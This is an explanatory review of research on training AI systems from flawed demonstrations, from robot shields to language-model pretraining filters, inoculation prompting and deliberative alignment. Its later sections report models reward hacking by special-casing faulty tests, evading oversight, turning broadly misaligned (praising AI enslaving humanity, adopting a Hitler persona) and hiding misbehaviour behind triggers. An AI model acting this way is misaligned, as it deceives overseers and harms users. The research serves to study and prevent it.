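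*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a learned shield on a real robot that picked up a bag. The same shield worked with a strong and a weak imitation policy, and it didn't intervene unnecessarily with the strong one. But the researchers counted only attempts in which the robot grasped the bag, 15 for each method, so their results can't show whether the shield made missed grasps more common.

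Among these studies, only explicit constraints were tested against actual rules on real robots, and only Römer and colleagues measured violation rates, for their shield. The real-robot tests of filtering, reweighting and conditioning all used task success or speed as the criterion. Researchers could compare the methods directly by using Römer and colleagues' energy limits to label each operator's demonstrations, training one policy with each method, and counting violations with the shield switched off.

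## Language-model pretraining on text that breaks the rules

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, some of whom insult others, post other people's phone numbers or ignore coding standards.

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used the same text and the same rule to compare filtering, reweighting and conditioning, which none of the driving and robot experiments did. Korbak's language models were small, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and each trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

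### Three rules and a program to check each one

The first rule was to avoid toxic language, meaning comments rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. A classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. The second rule was to avoid personal information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and a detection program counted each instance. The third was to follow PEP8, the style guide for Python code, and a standard checking program counted the violations on each line. The text for the first two rules came from the Pile, a public collection of documents, and the code for the third came from GitHub.

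For conditioning, Korbak and colleagues used "good" and "bad" control tokens, which describe the text after them. They marked a sentence or line "bad" if it contained even one item of personal information or one style violation. During generation, they started the text with the "good" token and blocked the "bad" one so that the model couldn't switch partway through. The filter was less strict because it judged whole documents by their average. For personal information, it allowed up to about one item per 3,500 characters, so some violations stayed in the data.

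They also tested unlikelihood training, which uses the bad examples as a warning. It minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{good tokens}}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid x)}\;+\;\alpha\sum_{\text{bad tokens}}\log\frac{1}{1-\pi(a\mid x)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second is close to zero when the model gives a bad token a low probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1.

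Unlikelihood training would work very well at a stop sign. The policy would have only two options, so every recorded rolled stop would push it toward a full stop, and it would learn to stop even if 99.5% of drivers rolled. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and making one less likely doesn't show which of the others is right. A toxic sentence also consists largely of ordinary words, and unlikelihood training makes those less likely too.

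### What each method removed

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the programs that had labeled the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditioning, a reduction of 92%. Conditioning was the best method for reducing both toxicity and personal information. Filtering was the best for reducing PEP8 violations and did well on the other two. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the other kinds of violation, and the two forms of reweighting reduced all three only slightly.

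The scores leave out violations that these programs miss. This matters most for toxicity, where the classifier only approximates human judgment, and less for PEP8, where the checker applies the written rules.

How large the performance loss looks depends on the measure. Korbak and colleagues measured general capability by how close a model's predictions were to those of a much larger OpenAI model, GPT-3 for text and Codex for code. By this measure, filtering reduced capability more than any other method on personal information and PEP8. However, when the code models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, filtering was the only remedy whose model solved as many problems as the ordinarily trained one. Measuring closeness to GPT-3 also favors models trained the way GPT-3 was, as Korbak and colleagues point out, so part of the apparent loss may be harmless.

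They also fine-tuned the text models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A network with no pretraining averaged 53.4.

| Method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditioning | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
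| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Reweighting probably did poorly partly because of its settings. In reward-weighted regression for toxicity, scores ran from −1 to 0 and $\beta$, which controls how much the weights differ, was 1, so the most toxic sentence still counted 37% as much as a completely clean one. For personal information, $\beta$ was 10. A 100-character sentence containing an email address had a score of −0.01 and kept 99.9% of its weight, which made the method practically the same as ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues chose these values after comparing several, but they don't report how much toxicity or personal information a stronger weighting would have removed.

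The two weighted methods' loss of capability on the toxicity task may have a separate cause. They processed 16 times as much text per update as the other methods, so they made only a sixteenth as many updates. On the personal-information task, where batch sizes were equal, their GLUE scores were close to normal.

### Adversarial prompts

These scores come from text that the models wrote without a prompt. Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, write prompts designed to provoke violations. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four earlier prompts, chosen mostly from those that had worked best, and it wrote 20 new ones.

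Every model got worse as the rounds went on, with no sign of leveling off. Conditioning and filtering were generally the most robust methods. After ten rounds, the conditioned models' scores for toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times better than those of ordinary models. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method against toxic prompts but the least robust for personal information.

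Averages over many prompts can hide a bad worst case. The most effective toxic prompt found for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditioned model. But the conditioned model did worse on personal information. Its worst prompt, a list of email addresses, produced responses with 0.058 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. Apparently the "good" marker had little influence once the preceding text made another address very likely.

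### Starting early or late

AI developers usually pretrain a model on ordinary text and correct its behavior afterwards. To test this approach, Korbak and colleagues trained models normally on the first half or the first 90% of the text, then applied the remedies to the rest. Conditioning from the start always did better than conditioning later. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditioning throughout, 0.0018 with conditioning on the second half, and 0.0023 with conditioning on the last tenth. The model conditioned from the start took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to reach the violation level that a late-conditioned model reached after one.

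A late start also meant fewer labeled examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Even the last tenth of training is much more than fine-tuning normally uses. Korbak and colleagues cite fine-tuning runs that used between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget.

### Removing knowledge from larger models

Later studies used larger models, and some had a different goal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts relevant to biological weapons by filtering their training data. Writing the biology papers broke no rule, so this isn't a case of inherited violations, but it shows what filtering can do under favorable conditions.

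The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of specialized vocabulary, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The final phase used more scientific text, and there the same filter removed 9.4% of the documents. A second version, which let a classifier approve harmless documents among those flagged, removed 5%. The filtered models repeated a little text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

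The test used multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Because models can often guess the answer from the wording of the options, O'Brien and colleagues excluded questions that other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, and the filtered ones scored 33.9% (with the classifier) and 34.7% (without it). Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the model's margin over guessing. When models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

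The performance loss was small. With the classifier version, the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension rose slightly.

Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they were more resistant to relearning it than models with the best existing safeguards applied after training. Those safeguards wore off even when the extra training used unrelated encyclopedia text. But the filtered models readily used a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one, so filtering had removed the facts without making the models less likely to discuss them.

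Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model on medical text with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for a document-filtered model. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

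Token filtering has the same advantage over document filtering as labeling each approach to a stop sign has over labeling whole drives. Rathi and Radford also tried a gentler version in which the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. This is a third option besides keeping or deleting text, since the model sees an example without learning to imitate it.

### Keeping toxic text on purpose

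*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models less likely to write it but also worse at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model that recognizes toxicity better is also easier to correct.

The researchers trained models with about one billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web text, and gave different models different amounts of additional text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity.

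One of these, steering, finds directions in the network's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. Another, direct preference optimization, trains the model to favor the better of two answers. Each cell below gives the toxicity on two sets of prompts (from 0 to 100), then the prediction loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for all three.

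| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
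| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

Without correction, the model reproduced the forum's toxicity, as cloning theory predicts. With every correction tested, however, the model trained on toxic text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Toxicity under steering began to rise again once more than 10% of the pretraining text was toxic.

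The advantage is smaller than it looks at the strongest settings, because the same amount of steering did more damage to the model trained on toxic text. It is fairer to compare models with similar prediction loss, such as the toxic-trained model under medium steering (2.85) and the clean model under strong steering (2.88). The toxic-trained model scored 8.2 for toxicity on the first set of prompts, against 19.8 for the clean model, but 14.3 against 13.3 on the second. The benefit is clearer with gentler corrections such as direct preference optimization, which worked much better after toxic pretraining and left the two models with almost the same prediction loss.

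Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than separate internal dimensions, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the data, a correction that suppresses it also disturbs those unrelated concepts. As evidence, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity recognized toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the model trained on clean text.

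They also compared steering with a form of conditioning that labeled each training text as toxic or non-toxic. When asked for non-toxic text, the conditioned model had toxicity scores of 19.0 and 30.1 and a prediction loss of 2.73. Weak steering after pretraining with 10% toxic text did better on all three measures. But 4chan is an extreme source that a classifier can easily distinguish from ordinary web pages. A habit that recurs in otherwise normal text, like rolling through stop signs in otherwise careful driving, might be harder to isolate.

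### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the subjects of harmful text in the training data but changed how they were presented. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and used another language model to rewrite text scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks or history involved. They also used a language model to turn the worst text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and to turn those conversations into articles explaining why the request was wrong. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on about 600 billion tokens.

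Finally, they inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' markers, this tag is one the model learns to predict near harmful content. When the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. This resembles a shield, but it doesn't guarantee safe output, because if all the continuations are unsafe, some of them will still survive.

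All the models then had the same safety training, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. To see whether this effect would last, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tried the harmful requests again. The last column gives the average score on nine standard tests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
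| Only the safest text | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The above and refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| The above and moral explanations | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The above with warning tags and SafeBeam | about 8% | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it, but the difference was only five percentage points and they don't report repeated training runs. The later improvements are much larger. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when they are present from the start.

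In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials to study timing. They added the rewritten text and refusals at the start of training, after 20% or 60% of it, or never, and used only safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the models that received these additions after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, including the additions from the start worked best.

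This qualifies the earlier advice to start as soon as possible but doesn't contradict it. Korbak and colleagues' late-starting models had to unlearn unwanted behavior from unfiltered text, whereas Sam and colleagues' had seen only safe text. Starting early also did not appear to reduce performance. The average score on seven standard tests was 37.2% with an immediate start and 36.1% with safe text only.

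### Does a model need to see bad examples?

These results seem to conflict, since filtering worked very well for O'Brien and colleagues but backfired for Maini and colleagues. To investigate, O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful requests being granted.

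They suggest that the outcome depends on what the filter is meant to remove. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads those documents can't easily work the facts out. A tendency, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, needs no precise information. A model can assemble an insult from words it learned in harmless sentences, so it can still be insulting even if every insult is removed from the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly judges that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors.

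Image generators show the same limit. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained without any unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. Further training on only safe images increased the share of unsafe images they produced.

But the distinction between habits and knowledge doesn't fit all the evidence. Breaking PEP8 is a habit, and filtering was the best remedy for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also concerns a tendency, that of a model to act against its users' or developers' intentions. Removing discussions of AI from the pretraining text reduced this behavior, but adding made-up examples of AI systems behaving well, at about 1% of the tokens, reduced it far more.

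A better predictor may be whether the remaining data show the right action in the same situation. Filtering out badly formatted Python leaves plenty of well-formatted code for the same kinds of task, just as removing rolled stops leaves full stops at the same crossings. Filtering out harmful web text leaves almost no examples of someone declining a harmful request, because web pages seldom contain any. The model therefore has little to imitate when it receives such a request. The refusals that Maini and colleagues added supply the missing demonstrations.

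If this is right, their results are weaker evidence about the value of bad examples than they first appear. Their best model before they added the tags was trained on rewritten text, refusals and explanations, but not on the original harmful text. They didn't add the same refusals and explanations to unfiltered web text, which would have shown whether the original text still helps. Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it does, but only for toxicity, in small models and with an unusually distinctive source.

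Filtering is clearly better than conditioning for removing knowledge, because conditioning leaves the knowledge in the model, where the bad label or fine-tuning may bring it out. Personal information involves both knowledge and habit. A filter can keep a real person's phone number out of the model, but writing something that looks like a phone number is a habit. Korbak and colleagues' detector counted real and invented details alike, so their results don't show which kind conditioning reduced.

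Filtering out knowledge also doesn't necessarily make a model harder to correct. Rathi and Radford found that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Apparently, a model can learn to decline questions on a subject it knows little about.

None of the text models in these filtering and labeling experiments had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so the balance could differ in the much larger models that companies deploy. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training tolerate and even benefit from low-quality text. That study examined poor-quality text rather than text that breaks rules, and a model can gain general ability from bad text while also learning to reproduce its faults.

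Developers currently combine the approaches. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual and other unsuitable content from the pretraining text and deleted sensitive personal information. They then trained a separate copy of the model on examples of the principles it should follow, and used that copy as one of two teachers for the final model. The report doesn't measure how much each step contributed.

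## Language-model fine-tuning on flawed demonstrations

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on example answers to requests. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is behavior cloning on a smaller scale, with the request as part of the situation. Filtering looks easier here than in pretraining because a fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, so developers can check every one for violations.

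People can write the example answers, but developers increasingly use other language models to write them. Models wrote the demonstrations in nearly all the experiments below, and some of the effects depend on that.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a perfect filter is enough. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Their programming problems came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

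The demonstrator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the learner was the same model. Azarbal and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They had the model solve the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They removed the hacks. They drew ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and another model screened the results. The dataset had only 146 solutions, so they could also inspect it by hand, and they caught two or three hacks that the screening had missed.
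3. They trained the model on the honest solutions, with the instruction deleted from the prompts.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same honest solutions made it hack less when the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts.

This probably happened because the model wrote out its reasoning before each program, and the filter checked only the program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the smallest-number example, it considered working around the faulty test before writing the correct program. Training on these texts with the instruction deleted taught the model to bring up the tests unprompted, which apparently made it more likely to hack them.

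Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o hacked more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But all of them hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. This suggests that the honest programs reduce hacking while the reasoning increases it, and that the net effect depends on how often the model hacked before training.

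Azarbal and colleagues report that training on these honest solutions caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the training on hacks kept the instruction in the prompts, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. The study covers just one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. It also doesn't test training on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers think this effect is almost certainly not why current commercial models hack.

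None of the demonstrators were people, and people seldom write down their reasoning as they work. A partial parallel is a driver who approaches a stop sign fast but still comes to a full stop. A filter that checks only for the full stop would keep that demonstration. In both cases, the obvious remedy is to also filter what led up to the action.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

In that experiment, a reader could at least find the problem in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this seems impossible. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait, but a "student" model trained on the remaining numbers also came to prefer owls.

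The same thing happened with a more serious trait, misalignment. Here, that means a tendency to act against the intentions of users or developers. According to Nature Asia's summary of the published paper (2026), students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

If no sequence looks worse than any other, even a very strict filter can't help. A developer would have to reject the teacher rather than individual examples.

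Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. One possible explanation is that the parameter change that gave the teacher its trait also slightly changed the numbers it writes. Training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate those numbers would then move its parameters in the same direction. Training an unrelated network on them would change its parameters in ways that have nothing to do with owls. However, Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear, and that most of the traits they tested, such as favorite animals and trees, were simple.

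*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The original experiments reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through that service, so it is hard to check whether LoRA also explains those results.

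A person shares no parameters with a language model, so human-written examples shouldn't transmit traits in this way. They can still contain visible bad habits, but developers can filter for those. The risk of transmission arises when a developer replaces flawed human examples with cleaner ones from a related model. Such transmission may also have contributed to the results of the reward-hacking study, where the effect was strongest when GPT-4o-mini learned from its own solutions.

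### When a narrow fault spreads

Training on bad examples can have much wider effects than the model copying them at the rate at which they appear, so even a few that a filter misses could do harm. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found these wider effects in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to programming requests that contained insecure code written by a language model, with no warning to the user.

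The trained model inherited the flaw in its demonstrations, writing insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2026). But it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it stated that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment because no demonstrator had done anything of the kind.

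In the original experiments (Betley et al., *Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), the broader misalignment did not appear when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that the model learns something about the kind of assistant that would write such code. An assistant that hides security flaws from its users, unlike one that supplies them for a class, is probably malicious in other ways.

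Training on minor violations can also lead to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after fine-tuning on hacks that caused little harm, a model's rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, hacking that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the model didn't have to generalize very far.

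### How few bad examples are enough

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful answers written by GPT-4.1. This appeared to solve the problem. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions less than 0.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so less than 2.1% of the time.

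The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles a programming task. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference for GPT-4o, and some misalignment remained at 5%. An imperfect filter can easily leave that much. For instance, when 30% of drivers rolled, the detector that catches 90% of rolled stops left data in which 4.3% of the examples were rolled stops.

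In another test, GPT-4.1 wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. GPT-4o was then trained on a set in which 20% of the recipes were fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An even smaller share of the data changed GPT-4.1's behavior when it was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless ones. The 90 answers, less than 3% of the data, used an unusual format. When a prompt requested that format, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

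Dubiński and colleagues think that fine-tuning both changes the model's general behavior and teaches it to behave differently in contexts that resemble the bad examples. Mixing in good examples counteracts the general change, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning when the bad behavior applies. A driving policy does the same when it learns to roll through stop signs at quiet crossings and stop at busy ones. Unlike in the driving case, the language model's behavior in contexts resembling the bad examples was much worse than anything in its training data.

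Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of the questions with the Python instruction, though this was still about ten times its rate without the instruction. Changing the learning schedule seems less promising. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules for one dataset and found none that clearly reduced broad misalignment while fitting the training data as well.

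Insecure code written by people could also cause emergent misalignment. Unlike subliminal learning, emergent misalignment doesn't seem to require a related teacher, since the insecure code did not come from the models that learned from it. But human programmers mostly introduce security flaws by mistake, and their code also contains many signs of good intentions. These experiments don't show how a model would generalize from such a mixture.

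### Asking for the bad behavior during training

The result with the security class led to a form of conditioning called inoculation prompting. In the training prompts, developers instruct the model to produce the unwanted behavior, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025.

The instruction labels the bad examples, like the "bad" control token that Korbak and colleagues used in pretraining. But their models then generated text under the "good" label, which they had seen many times in training. In inoculation prompting, every example may have the same instruction. In that case, the loss doesn't directly constrain what the model does without the instruction, so the method relies on the model keeping its earlier good behavior.

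*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with mathematics answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. In a second dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the researchers added the instruction only to the Spanish ones. The trained model reliably answered in French.

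They suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted habit less surprising. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 0.1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to. The loss on a Spanish answer is then 6.9 without the instruction and 0.11 with it. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn about Spanish, but the capital letters are about as surprising as before.

This explanation requires the model to understand the instruction beforehand. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction. A similar test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, was less successful. A driving network that doesn't understand language would have no comparable prior understanding to use, although a vision-language-action model might.

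Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the bad behavior before fine-tuning, because such instructions protect better against that behavior afterwards. To prevent reward hacking, for example, they requested code that works only on the supplied test cases. The method reduced unwanted behavior across four settings without much loss of the abilities the training was meant to teach.

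### How much inoculation removes

Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Surprisingly, the answers in the third dataset cause misalignment even though they aren't harmful. The instruction almost eliminated the misalignment from all three datasets, and the models did not become significantly worse at following instructions in general.

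However, Tan and colleagues found that the models still showed the narrow behavior they had been trained on, even without the instruction. A model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. The researchers suggest this happened because the instruction described malice in general, not the specific fault. This is a serious limitation for anyone concerned about inherited violations, because the instruction kept the violation from spreading to other behavior but did not remove it. The Spanish example shows that an instruction can also suppress the demonstrated habit, but only if it names that habit.

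*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in models with 6.9 billion parameters from between 6.6% and 7.3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. It worked about equally well for an ordinary model and for two models whose pretraining had been designed to improve their behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has started to use inoculation in training its Claude models. They cite a study by the company in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. That study used reinforcement learning, so it isn't direct evidence about learning from demonstrations.

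Inoculation sometimes weakens the desired habit too. Inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1 less likely to learn to write in capital letters, but it did not have this effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) explains how such losses can occur. If every training prompt has the same added sentence, the model may learn to show all its new habits, good and bad, only when that sentence is present. Rephrasing the sentence from one example to the next weakens this link, which can bring back the desired habit but also brings back some of the unwanted one.

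### When the behavior returns

Inoculation prompting, like other forms of conditioning, leaves a model able to break the rules. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler answers with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs when the model had no special instruction. But when they restored the training instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation.

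Other instructions could also bring the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied greatly between runs. With the instruction to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and the persona returned only with prompts very close to the original.

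Models inoculated against insecure code also gave misaligned answers again under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The security-class version of the data had appeared safe in the original study, but when Dubiński and colleagues presented questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

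They also looked for ways to reduce the problem, using wrong answers to trivia questions as the bad examples. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to other questions when the inoculation instruction was present.

| Learner | Source of the wrong answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model (Qwen3-32B) | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 18.4% |
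| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with the reasoning deleted afterwards | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning | 3.1% |

Learning from its own answers helped GPT-4.1 but did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test. Human-written answers always come from another source, so they may be among the less favorable cases. Including the reasoning probably helps because it explains why the answer is wrong, for example because the user asked for a wrong answer as part of a game. But in the study of reward hacking, including the reasoning made the results worse because the researchers had removed the instruction that explained it.

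*Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* sets out two explanations for the method's success. In the first, the instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training does not push the model to change its general behavior. In the second, the model becomes just as misaligned as it otherwise would, but learns to act that way only when the instruction is present. Under either explanation, the model would behave well in an ordinary test without the instruction, but under the second, adding the instruction would trigger the misaligned behavior.

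The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions did not protect against emergent misalignment, which favors the first explanation. But *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that arbitrary fixed sentences can keep a habit from spreading, which favors the second. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (2026), inoculated models were almost never misaligned without the instruction, but misalignment returned when the instruction was restored. Both processes may contribute, to degrees that depend on the data and the instruction.

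It is hard to predict which prompts will bring the behavior back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), whether a prompt is worded like the inoculation instruction is only a partial guide, and whether it produces similar activity inside the network is a better one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes not pairing every example with the same instruction, to preserve desired habits and narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted behavior.

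Developers who know which examples are bad can at least test their model with prompts that resemble them. If they don't know, they are unlikely to guess which cues trigger the bad behavior, and good behavior on standard questions is weak evidence that the model will behave well on other prompts.

### Teaching a model to reason from written rules

OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. Unlike inoculation prompting, it requires a written standard of good behavior. The developers write rules about which requests the model should fulfill, which it should refuse and how it should answer in difficult cases.

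The demonstrator is a model that receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning about how they apply before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the best ones. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a judge model that has the rules.

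The fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment follows the same steps as Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. In both, a model answers under an instruction, a filter selects good answers, and the model is trained on them without the instruction. In the experiment, the instruction encouraged hacking, and it still influenced the reasoning in the answers that passed the filter. Deliberative alignment uses the same effect for a good purpose.

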